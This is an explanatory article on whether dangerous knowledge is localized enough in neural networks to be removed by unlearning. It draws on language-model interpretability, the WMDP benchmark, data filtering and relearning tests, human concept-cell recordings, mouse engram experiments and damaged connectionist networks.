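# When dangerous knowledge is localized enough in a neural network to be removed

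## What does it mean for knowledge to be localized in a network?

Localization is the degree to which a piece of knowledge depends on a small, identifiable part of a neural network. The word also refers to the process of finding that part. Localization matters for safety because large language models learn from text that includes material on pathogens, poisons and ways of breaking into computers. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from the trained model itself. A related technique, knowledge editing, changes a chosen fact by altering some of the model's weights. Either technique can avoid damaging the model's other abilities only if the knowledge sits in parts of the network that little else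 depends on.

### Weights, layers and training

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its basic element, the neuron (older texts write "unit"), multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activity. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activities change with every input. Much of the confusion about localization comes from failing to distinguish the two.

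Present-day language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, at the end of "The capital of France is", a head can copy forward what earlier layers have computed about "France". The MLP block works on each token separately, running its vector through a wide row of neurons and adding the result back to the vector. Since heads and blocks all add to the same vector, a later layer can reuse, repeat or cancel what an earlier one added.

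Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token of a text, a loss *L* measures how wrong the prediction was, and calculus gives the gradient: for each weight *w*, the rate at which *L* would change if *w* rose slightly. Every weight then takes a small step the other way,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Nothing in this procedure assigns a fact to a place. A sentence about anthrax and a sentence about yeast will in general adjust many of the same weights, and the knowledge ends up wherever it happens to lower the loss.

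### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

Where a network can store knowledge depends a good deal on how its activity represents things. In a localist code, one unit represents one thing. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, compare this to a keyboard with one key per character. Such a code is easy to read and keeps memories from interfering with each other, but *N* on-off neurons can represent only *N* things. In a distributed code, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps represent many things, which allows up to 2^*N* patterns. A sparse code lies between the two, with a small share of the units active for any one thing.

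In a group of ten neurons, having more active at once, up to five, allows more patterns but increases the overlap between them. With one active at a time, there are ten patterns and no overlap. With two active, there are 45 patterns, and two drawn at random share 0.4 of a neuron on average (k²/N for *k* active neurons out of *N*). With five active, there are 252 patterns, but two drawn at random share 2.5 neurons on average, half of the active neurons in each.

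Overlap between stored patterns helps a network generalize. *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, gives the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Gorillas have a similar pattern, so the same weight changes also raise the network's expectation that gorillas like onions, with no extra mechanism. To store the new item without erasing old ones, the network changes a very large number of weights very slightly, and the effects on unrelated items mostly cancel. Each connection helps store many patterns, so no single place holds any one of them. The chapter is not about removal, but it implies that undoing the weight changes for chimpanzees would also shift the answer about gorillas.

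Hinton and colleagues did not think this ruled out localization on a larger scale. Separate modules can handle very different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, while each module uses a distributed code internally. They call this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Whether a body of dangerous knowledge is localized enough to remove therefore depends largely on whether it is more like a module or more like one item inside a module.

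Superposition complicates localization in language models. It means that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. (A feature is any property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".) In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were common, but represented all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon, when each was rare enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this works because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other, which makes them natural candidates for superposition. Specialist knowledge about pathogens is presumably rare in ordinary text, so it may be stored this way, which would make it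 harder to localize.

A neuron can respond to several unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, points out that features may be at right angles to one another but tilted relative to the neurons. An engineer can then delete one feature's direction without affecting the others. In the pentagon, however, where five features share two dimensions, deleting one feature's direction collapses the other four onto a line.

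How much large models depend on superposition is still unsettled. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) see ample evidence that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that plain MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating superposed features. This is encouraging for finding a small set of neurons behind a behavior, but those neurons may also serve other behaviors.

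### Four claims in one word

When someone reports that a model's knowledge of a subject is localized in, say, layer 7, the report can mean any of four things.

1. Readout: an observer can recover the knowledge from the activity there.
2. Use: the model relies on that activity when it answers.
3. Storage: the weights there hold the knowledge, so that without their training on the subject the model would have to learn it afresh.
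4. Exclusivity: those weights do little else.

Clean removal needs storage and exclusivity together. Most experiments test readout or use, which are easier.

The usual test of readout is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's activity. A probe can succeed even when the knowledge is very spread out. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, trained probes for toxic language on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. The probe at layer 11 drew on a great many dimensions, none of them dominant, and probes from different layers mostly pointed in quite different directions.

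A network can also keep knowledge it no longer uses. Atil and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues on a model given preference training to make it less toxic. The weight vectors that promote toxic output remained largely unchanged. Small shifts elsewhere in the model had redirected its activity to bypass them, so someone testing only its behavior would have concluded that the toxicity was gone.

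The hardest claim to establish is that particular weights store a piece of knowledge. An attribution method can rank weights by their apparent contribution to an answer, but checking that ranking against another attribution method shows only that the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call this circular and avoid it by choosing in advance which weights will store the knowledge. They divided 1,200 invented personal profiles into six groups and let each group update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. However, the ordinary text in the training mix updated every weight, so the weights that store a profile also serve general language. Exclusive storage also looks doubtful in models trained without such restrictions. Boglioni and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues in which attribution picked out largely the same neurons for different memorized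 passages.

A network with three weights can show how exclusivity differs from other aspects of localization. Suppose one output neuron indicates whether a substance dissolves in water. It adds up the signals from three input units, each connected with a weight of 0.5, and outputs yes if the sum reaches 1. An invented toxin activates units 1 and 2, sugar activates 1 and 3, salt activates 2 and 3, and chalk activates only unit 3.

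| Substance | Intact | Connection 1 cut | Connection 2 cut | Weights reset to 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 1.0, yes | 0.5, no | 0.5, no | 0.6, no |
| Sugar | 1.0, yes | 0.5, no | 1.0, yes | 1.1, yes |
| Salt | 1.0, yes | 1.0, yes | 0.5, no | 1.1, yes |
| Chalk | 0.5, no | 0.5, no | 0.5, no | 0.8, no |

We can treat connections 1 and 2 as the place where the toxin fact is localized. An observer who measures the signals there can read off the answer, since they already add up to 1. The network uses those signals, and the two weights store the fact. But exclusivity fails, because cutting connection 1 also removes the fact about sugar and cutting connection 2 also removes the one about salt, so no cut removes the toxin fact alone.

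The last column shows that resetting all three weights does remove the toxin fact while keeping every other answer. It does this by strengthening connection 3, which the toxin fact did not depend on. So a failure of exclusivity rules out clean deletion but not clean retraining. Experiments are needed to determine whether retraining can find such a solution in a network with billions of weights and far more to preserve.

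### Two measures of concentration

Neuroscientists often measure concentration with the Treves-Rolls sparseness,

a = (mean r)² / mean(r²),

where *r* is the activity of each neuron. For the pattern (1,0,0,0) the mean is 0.25 and its square 0.0625; the mean of the squares is 0.25; so a = 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25. For (1,1,1,1) both parts equal 1 and a = 1. Confusingly, a low sparseness value means a sparse code. The scale runs from 1/N, with a single neuron active, up to 1, and some papers turn it round by reporting 1 − a.

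Researchers can compute *a* across neurons for one stimulus, as here, or across stimuli for one neuron, to see how selective it is. Rolls (2017) warns in *Cortical coding* that both results depend heavily on the set of stimuli. A more basic problem for removal is that *a* describes activity but does not measure overlap between patterns. If the toxin and sugar both produce the pattern (1,0,0,0), each scores 0.25, which is as sparse as four neurons allow, but the two cannot be separated.

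A more direct measure uses ablation, which means switching off or deleting part of a network to see what is lost. The measure is the smallest share of weights whose ablation removes most of a capability, say nine tenths of the score above chance. This share means little without the collateral damage, which is the loss of wanted knowledge, because destroying a few weights that every computation passes through will remove knowledge of virology along with the ability to write a sentence. In the toy network, the smallest share is one weight in three, and the collateral damage is one of the three harmless answers.

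No one can test every subset of billions of weights, so a published count of the weights that hold a piece of knowledge is an upper limit. A smaller set may be enough. Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. If a network stores two copies of a fact, removing either one alone leaves the other in place, so neither will seem necessary.

### What counts as dangerous knowledge

Most experiments on removing dangerous knowledge rely on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels. General science, such as what mitochondria do, should stay in the model. Direct instructions for causing mass harm are the real worry, but publishing questions about them would be dangerous. WMDP therefore tests the level in between, which covers precursors, neighbors and components of the hazardous knowledge, such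 as methods for reconstructing viruses or for analyzing software for weaknesses. Experts wrote four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, based on models of how an attack would proceed. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but the set now in use has 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026).

An unlearning experiment also needs two bodies of text. The forget set is the data whose knowledge is to go, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge is to stay. Many methods minimize a combined loss,

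L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

in which the first term disrupts the model's activity on the forget set, the second holds its activity on the retain set close to the original, and α sets the balance. For biology Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the questions as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still follows much the same recipe.

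The choice of what to measure matters because an average score can hide severe damage to knowledge closely related to what was removed. The unlearning method CUT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its college biology score barely changed. But its score on the virology part of the same exam fell from 52.4% to 22.9%.

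As WMDP's makers acknowledge, a high score does not make a model dangerous, because carrying out an attack takes planning and practical skill that no multiple-choice question tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attaches the same caution to its chemistry results, and *SciHazard* (2026) criticizes WMDP for testing only recall. To support using WMDP as a proxy, Li and colleagues compared scores on the public questions with scores on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The scores matched both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the middle level tracks some of the more dangerous material, but it is not evidence about practical ability.

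Multiple-choice questions can be answered correctly without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore added a subset of 868 questions that other models could not guess from the choices alone, and a version that hides the choices and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Because such shortcuts work, a model that knew no virology but was good at exams ought to score above chance, which is 25%. A score near 25% may therefore mean that the removal method has broken the model's handling of the whole subject.

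### The standard for removal

According to Atil and colleagues, unlearning began as an attempt to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the model. Removal therefore succeeds if the model then behaves like one that never saw the data. Researchers usually can't guarantee this exactly for large models, but they can build the comparison model by data filtering, which means training a model without the dangerous data.

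O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models scored at chance on the version of the test with hidden choices and lost no measurable general ability. They could still answer questions about a passage in the prompt, so the standard applies only to knowledge stored in the weights.

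Knowledge that a method has merely hidden can return with a little further training, so an unlearned model must do more than match the filtered model immediately after removal. The relearning test trains the unlearned model further to see how quickly the removed knowledge comes back. Any model, including the filtered one, can learn virology from enough virology papers, so the test compares how fast they learn. If A(t) is the test score after *t* steps of further training, removal has succeeded when A(t) rises no faster for the unlearned model than for the filtered model. This is a demanding standard, because the filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as long as the best alternatives that O'Brien and colleagues applied after training.

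The standard can identify methods that remove too much as well as those that remove too little. Circuit breaking, one of those alternatives, scrambles a model's activity on harmful text. On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, it produced lower scores than filtering did, and therefore lower scores than real ignorance would produce. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text then quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

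## How concentrated are memories in the brain?

Neuroscientists asked where a memory is stored, and whether a surgeon could cut it out, long before anyone trained a language model. The American psychologist Karl Lashley gave the first systematic answer in the 1920s. He removed pieces of cortex, the brain's outer layer, from rats, varying the size and position of the cuts, and tested how well the rats learned and remembered mazes. As Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mapping memory at scale*, he found no single cortical region that these memories required. He concluded that the loss depends on how much cortex the surgeon removes (mass action) and hardly at all on which piece, because one part can do the work of another (equipotentiality).

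A maze is a poor test of a single memory because a rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch or the feel of its turns, and may remember something of each. Lashley's cuts also removed enormous numbers of neurons. His results are evidence against a memory being stored at one compact site in the cortex, but they are compatible with it depending on relatively few, scattered neurons. Removing any tenth of the tissue would then remove about a tenth of each memory's neurons, and the damage would look like mass action. Recordings from single neurons are needed to tell whether a memory depends on few neurons or many.

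### Concept cells

Such recordings in people come mostly from patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons implant electrodes for several days to find where the seizures start, and fine wires at the tips record individual neurons nearby. Many of the electrodes sit in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus and supports memory for facts and events. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe the usual procedure. The patient looks at about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and relatives, each shown six times for one second. Each wire picks up several neurons, so software separates their signals by shape. Without that step, the most selective neurons are easy to miss. In one recording, a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal and almost nothing else produced only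 1% of the signals on its wire.

The most famous of these neurons fired in response to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 pictures of other people and things. Some neurons also fire when a person's name is written or spoken, so they respond to the person rather than to how a picture looks. This is why they are called "concept cells". On average they respond to 1–3% of the pictures. The method can hardly produce a lower figure, because responding to just one picture in 100 already amounts to 1%.

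In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, got below this floor by also counting the neurons that responded to nothing. They treated each neuron as either responding or not, in which case the Treves-Rolls sparseness *a* is simply the share of things a neuron responds to. If a neuron responds to *s* pictures out of *S*, the likelihood of a given *a* is proportional to

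a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s).

Waydo and colleagues took every value of *a* to be equally likely at the start, extended the calculation to groups of neurons, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 recording sessions. The resulting distribution for *a* peaked at 0.23%, which later papers often quote as the share of neurons that take part in representing each concept. But the mean of the same distribution was 0.54%, and a looser criterion for a response moved the peak to 0.70%. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

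The human medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so even the low figure of 0.23% means 2.3 million neurons per concept. An adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so at 0.54% each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. Waydo and colleagues regard their estimates as upper limits, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent for the whole session and because the pictures showed familiar things, which tend to excite more neurons. Rey and colleagues, who cite the same analysis, put the number at under a million neurons per concept.

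These numbers are the main reason researchers who record concept cells deny that the cells are "grandmother cells", each standing for one person or thing. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) traces the term to a joke the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in a 1969 lecture, about a fictional surgeon who removes the cells that encode a patient's mother. Afterwards the patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own. Such a clean removal requires cells that encode nothing else, but real concept cells often respond to more than one person or thing. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, and another neuron responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. A neuron that fires at only one picture out of 100 might well have fired at something outside the set.

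The dispute continues. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely, and lists the neuroscientist Horace Barlow and the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers as allies. Part of the disagreement is about words, since a defender can always reply that the Skywalker neuron stands for one broader thing, the Jedi. That reply is harder to make for a neuron that De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016) describe in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*. It responded to three of a patient's relatives and two celebrities, but not to every relative in the set. However the neuron is labeled, deleting it would remove part of how the brain represents all five people.

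### How much do memories overlap?

Suppose each concept uses a fraction *g* of *N* neurons, or *gN* neurons, picked at random. By the k²/N rule for chance overlap, two unrelated concepts share *g²N* neurons, a fraction *g* of each concept's own. *When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) starts from this calculation with *g* at 0.23%. In a billion neurons, two unrelated concepts would share about 5,300.

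De Falco and colleagues measured the overlap using 550 responsive units from 49 patients. They scored how closely two pictured people or places were related by how often their names appear together on web pages. They then calculated how likely a neuron that responded to one picture was to respond to the other.

| Pair of concepts | Share of one concept's neurons that also serve the other | Number, out of 2.3 million |
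|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, by chance | 0.23% | about 5,300 |
| Weakly related or unrelated, measured | about 1% or less | up to about 23,000 |
| Closely related, measured | about 4% | about 92,000 |

Closely related concepts therefore share about 17 times as many neurons as expected by chance. The true difference between related and unrelated concepts may be larger than measured, because a web search can't detect personal associations, such as a patient connecting an actor with her brother.

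The overlap seems to help link memories. Gastaldi and colleagues simulated an attractor network, in which activating part of a stored pattern brings back the whole. In one version, two patterns merged once they shared more than 22% of their neurons, and recalling one always brought up the other. In a version with strong inhibition, the network could recall two patterns together only if they shared at least about 5%, and could no longer recall them separately at 50%. The measured overlap of 4–5% is close to that minimum. The minimum depends on the model's settings, but the match suggests that the shared neurons carry the association between two memories, so removing one memory would also damage its link to the other.

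On these figures, deleting every neuron for one concept would remove about 4% of the neurons for a closely related concept and a much smaller share of those for an unrelated one. An attractor network can usually compensate for losses that small. But a subject such as virology involves many concepts. Deleting the neurons for 100 unrelated concepts would remove 1 − (1 − 0.0023)^100, or 21%, of all the neurons, and deleting those for 1,000 would remove 90%. Related concepts share more neurons, so the real figures would be lower. Even so, a whole field can be far too distributed to remove from a code that is sparse enough for removing one concept.

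Neural recordings for broad categories also suggest that larger bodies of knowledge involve more neurons. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* describes decoders trained to distinguish five categories of picture using hippocampal activity from 24 patients. On average, 72–81% of the recorded neurons contributed to decoding a given category. However, decoding shows only that neural activity carries information about the category, not that the brain uses that information.

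Memories of single events look much sparser. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted, 2025) reanalyzed recordings from 55 patients who studied a series of pictures and later had to tell them from new ones. In the hippocampus, a few neurons fired very strongly at a few of the old pictures. When the researchers left out the strongest 0.25% of responses, the difference between old and new pictures disappeared. The effect appeared only for old pictures that the patients remembered. Tallman and colleagues present this as a rebuttal to the view that people store events in overlapping groups of concept cells. The evidence for that is fairly thin, because the hippocampal difference on its own fell short of significance across all the old pictures (p = 0.07), and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out some overlap.

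### Steering a memory into chosen neurons

Recordings only show which neurons respond to something, but experiments on mice can test whether a memory depends on them. An engram is the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain. In *Engram neurons*, Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023) list four criteria for an engram cell: it was active during learning, learning physically changed it, it became active again at recall, and either recall requires it or stimulating it triggers recall. Researchers typically require at least two of these.

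The most striking experiments begin before the animal has learned anything:

1. Researchers inject a virus into the lateral amygdala, a region that links sounds with danger. The virus gives a scattered minority of neurons extra CREB, a protein that makes them more excitable, meaning readier to fire.
2. The mouse hears a tone and then receives a shock to its feet. The more excitable neurons outcompete their neighbors for a place in the memory.
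3. The mouse later freezes when it hears the tone, which shows that it remembers.
4. Researchers kill the neurons with extra CREB and play the tone again.

Han, Josselyn and colleagues carried out the last step in *Selective Erasure of a Fear Memory* (2009), using mice in which a toxin killed only the neurons the virus had reached. The mice largely stopped freezing at the tone, and the memory did not return on its own. Killing a similar number of random neurons in the same region had no such effect. The mice could still learn to fear a tone afterwards, so the amygdala still worked.

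CREB does many things in a cell, but its effect on excitability seems to be what matters for recruitment. Guskjolen and Cembrowski cite experiments in which suppressing the excitability of CREB-rich neurons kept them out of the memory, while raising excitability without changing CREB brought neurons in. Natural fluctuations in excitability have the same effect. Which neurons store a memory therefore depends partly on which happen to be excitable at the time, and an experimenter can choose them in advance, much as Boglioni and colleagues chose the weights that would store their invented profiles. In humans, though, Tallman and colleagues found their sparse signal only in neurons whose firing rose when the picture appeared, not in neurons whose firing had been high all along, so excitability before the event may be only part of the explanation.

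The ablation experiment has two weaknesses as a demonstration of clean removal. First, the researchers knew which neurons to kill because they had steered the memory there. Second, the ability to learn something new shows that a region still functions, but it is little help in estimating how many older memories lost some of their neurons.

### One memory in many regions

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, tested whether fear memories are confined to the amygdala by studying a related memory, in which mice learn to expect shocks in a particular chamber. The researchers used mice whose neurons turn permanently fluorescent if they are active while a drug is present. Some mice received the drug in their home cage, others during training, and others during recall a day later. The researchers then made the brains transparent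 and counted the fluorescent cells in 247 regions.

Training and recall each activated more neurons than the home cage did in 117 regions. Roy and colleagues ranked these regions by an index that is high when training activates many more neurons than the home cage and recall activates about as many as training. In another group of mice, they marked the neurons active during training and, three days later, stained those active during recall. The two sets overlapped more than expected by chance in 88 regions.

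Activity alone cannot show that a region holds part of the memory, since a shock also causes pain and alarm. Roy and colleagues therefore made the training-activated neurons in 12 regions sensitive to light and shone light on them while the mice sat in a harmless chamber. This made the mice freeze when the neurons were in two regions already known to hold engram cells, in the hippocampus and amygdala, or in seven new ones spread over the thalamus, hypothalamus, midbrain, brainstem and frontal cortex. Stimulating random neurons in the new regions did not cause freezing, nor did stimulating the training-activated neurons in the remaining three regions. Two of those three were sensory areas that had not passed the earlier tests, but the third, a part of the thalamus, was among the 117. The 117 regions are therefore candidates, and the experiment confirmed only a few of them.

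Mice froze more when a drug, rather than light, activated engram cells in two regions together than in one, and more still with three regions. Adding a fourth did not increase freezing, and by then the mice froze about as much as in ordinary recall. Even though the memory was spread across regions, silencing the engram cells in either the hippocampus or the amygdala reduced recall while cells elsewhere remained intact. That drop may not last, however. Sierra and colleagues cite studies in which silencing engram cells led memory-related activity to shift to other parts of the network.

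A memory can also survive without affecting behavior. In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia* (2015), Ryan, Roy and colleagues trained mice to fear a chamber, marked the hippocampal neurons that were active, and immediately gave the mice a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. Without these proteins, the connections between the marked neurons do not strengthen normally. The next day the mice showed little fear in the chamber, which an ordinary memory test would have recorded as amnesia. But when the researchers stimulated the marked neurons directly with light, the mice froze as much as mice that had never received the drug. Such neurons are now called silent engram cells. Ryan and colleagues inferred that the pattern of connections among the neurons had stored the memory, but that ordinary cues needed stronger connections to retrieve it. The Han experiment left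 no such cells to stimulate in the amygdala, but the mapping results make it hard to rule out traces of that memory elsewhere.

### Why a sparse code is not a local one

The human recordings show a sparse but not local code, in which well under 1% of neurons respond to a given concept and each neuron responds to dozens of concepts. De Falco and colleagues also found that neighboring neurons, picked up by the same electrode, were no more likely than others to respond to related things. A surgeon who cut out the tissue around the Aniston neuron would therefore mostly remove unrelated memories.

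Scatter of this kind is much less of an obstacle in an artificial network, where an engineer can change any set of weights, wherever they are. The finding that memories share neurons applies more directly. However, brain recordings measure the activity of neurons, while memories depend largely on the connections between them, and a neuron has thousands of connections. Two memories could share a neuron but rely on different connections. Killing the neuron would damage both memories, but changing selected connections might spare one. Overlap between neurons therefore cannot be used to estimate overlap between weights.

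Language models may also store knowledge less sparsely than the hippocampus does. The hippocampus has to record single events quickly without overwriting earlier ones, and theorists explain its sparse code as protection against that interference. Rey and colleagues describe evidence that inhibitory neurons help keep the code sparse by suppressing all but the most strongly driven cells. Standard language-model training has no comparable step and builds up most knowledge from many small changes over many texts. The mouse experiments also concern a single association between a place or a tone and a shock, which is much simpler than knowing how to culture a virus.

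Finally, memories in the brain move over time. Sierra and colleagues describe an experiment in which the hippocampal neurons involved in learning had fallen silent by day 12, while neurons in the prefrontal cortex had matured and become able to support the memory. A trained model's weights, by contrast, stay the same until someone trains it further. Researchers can also delete some of the weights, test everything else the model knew, restore them and try a different set, which they can't do with the neurons of a mouse.

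## What happens when an artificial network with distributed memories is damaged?

In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists began damaging artificial networks to see whether the results resembled brain injury. Their field, connectionism, models the mind with networks of simple units. The networks were tiny by present standards, but researchers could inspect every weight and try any kind of damage. Their experiments are still the clearest demonstration of why it is hard to remove one memory from weights that many memories share.

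### Why no single place holds an item

Hinton and colleagues describe storing a fact through many slight weight changes. As an invented example, suppose that storing a fact about chimpanzees shifts 1,000 weights by 0.01 each, always in the direction that helps the fact, for a total effect of 10. Each shift is as likely to hinder an unrelated fact as to help it, so most of the shifts cancel and the typical effect on that fact is about 0.3 (0.01 × √1,000). If three quarters of the shifts also help the matching fact about gorillas and the rest hinder it, that fact gains 5. Reversing all 1,000 shifts would barely disturb the unrelated fact, but would weaken the gorilla fact half as much as the chimpanzee one.

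Later learning can make a network store similar facts more separately. Hinton and colleagues imagine that each ape's pattern has one part common to all apes and another peculiar to its species. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it at first links this fact to both parts. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections weaken the link to the common part, and the fact comes to depend on the chimpanzee part alone. If the other apes like onions too, the link to the common part grows stronger instead. On this account, a fact peculiar to one item should be easier to remove than one that follows from general knowledge.

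The same example also shows how local modules can contain distributed codes. One group of units represents whoever does the liking, and another represents the thing they like. Chimpanzees are one of many possible patterns over the whole first group, so no units in it are reserved for them. Destroying that group would leave the network unable to represent any animal in that role, and destroying a few of its units would blur many animals' patterns at once.

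Arbitrary facts might seem to need units of their own. The spelling of "cat" gives no clue to its meaning, and "cot" has to lead somewhere quite different. Hinton and colleagues showed that shared units can handle even this. In their scheme, letters activate a layer of intermediate units, each of which responds to a whole set of words and supports every feature of meaning that any word in its set has. A feature switches on only if all the active intermediate units support it. The chance that a given wrong feature switches on is

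f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u,

where *u* is the number of intermediate units that a word activates, *w* is the number of words that share each unit, and *p* is the share of words whose meaning includes the feature. With u = 10, w = 40 and p = 0.01, the chance is about 0.000013. Removing one of the ten units raises it to about 0.00004 for each of the 40 words that used the unit. All 40 words still work, but slightly less reliably. This is graceful degradation: damage makes many things a little worse and does not destroy any one of them.

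### A network that knew twenty words

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski built a network of this kind, and Hinton and colleagues summarize the results. It had 30 letter units (ten for each of three positions), 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units, with no direct connections from letter units to meaning units. The researchers gave each of 20 three-letter words a random meaning, in which each meaning unit had a 0.2 probability of being on. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time.

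Removing any one of the network's 20 intermediate units typically made it slightly less reliable on several words, so it had not given each of its 20 words a separate unit, though it had enough units to do so. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 mistakes, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of a different word. Connections among the meaning units normally pull a nearly correct pattern toward the closest familiar one, but after the damage they sometimes pulled it toward the wrong one. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury, make similar mistakes, such as reading "peach" as "apricot". A wrong answer from a damaged network is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, since most of the right pattern may still be there.

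In another test, the researchers added random noise to every connection to or from an intermediate unit. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 64.3%. (The starting figure was a little lower than before because the network had less time to settle on each answer.) Retraining then raised accuracy much faster than the original training had from the same level. When the researchers left a few words out of the retraining, the error rate on those words also fell substantially, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the retrained words. Hinton and colleagues regard this spontaneous recovery as a signature of distributed representations, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

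An example with two weights shows why retraining a damaged network on some items can also improve its output for others. Suppose the output is the sum of two signals, each with a weight of 1. Item A activates both signals and should give 2, while item B activates only the first and should give 1. Noise changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.8, so A gives 1.4 and B gives 0.6. Retraining on A alone raises both weights equally until they add up to 2, at 0.9 and 1.1. B now gives 0.9, so its error has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1 without any retraining on B.

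B could have become worse with different noise, but retraining on A halves B's squared error on average if the noise in the two weights is independent and equally large. Correcting A tends to move the shared weight back toward its original value, which suited both items, so they need nothing else in common. If B had shared no weight with A, retraining on A would not have helped it. This is one reason to give unlearned language models a relearning test. If an unlearning method has only disturbed shared weights, training on something else may repair them.

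Spontaneous recovery also depends on which connections are damaged. In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) used a network that had learned the meanings of 40 written words. It had a path from letters to meanings through intermediate units, and a loop of "clean-up" units that turned a roughly correct meaning into an exact one. Plaut cut enough connections to lower accuracy to about 20%, then retrained the network on half the words for 50 rounds. When he cut connections from the clean-up units, the practiced words passed 90% in under 20 rounds, and the unpracticed words rose from 20% to 68%. When he cut connections from the letters, the practiced words took more than 40 rounds to pass 90%, and the unpracticed words did not improve.

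Plaut's explanation is that words help each other recover when they need similar weight changes. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so practice on some of them helps the rest. But similar spellings don't go with similar meanings, so a weight change near the letters that helps one word does little for another. The same difference may explain why therapy generalizes in only some patients. One patient whose therapy did generalize, a postal worker with a head injury, practiced half of the 54 common words he had misread. His accuracy rose from 44% to 100% on those words and from 44% to 85% on the others. Some other patients improved only on the words they practiced.

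Spontaneous recovery is therefore good evidence that items share weights, but items may still share weights when it doesn't occur. Plaut also found that retraining on words atypical of their category helped the unpracticed words more than retraining on typical ones, so a relearning test with one set of texts could miss knowledge that another set would bring back.

### What selective damage proves

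Claims about localization usually rest on damage that harms one ability and spares another. One such result proves little, because the harmed ability may just demand more of a part that both abilities use. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a bad knee, which may stop someone running but not walking. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses the first ability but keeps the second, while another patient shows the reverse. For example, one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The traditional inference is that the brain has separate modules for the two kinds of word.

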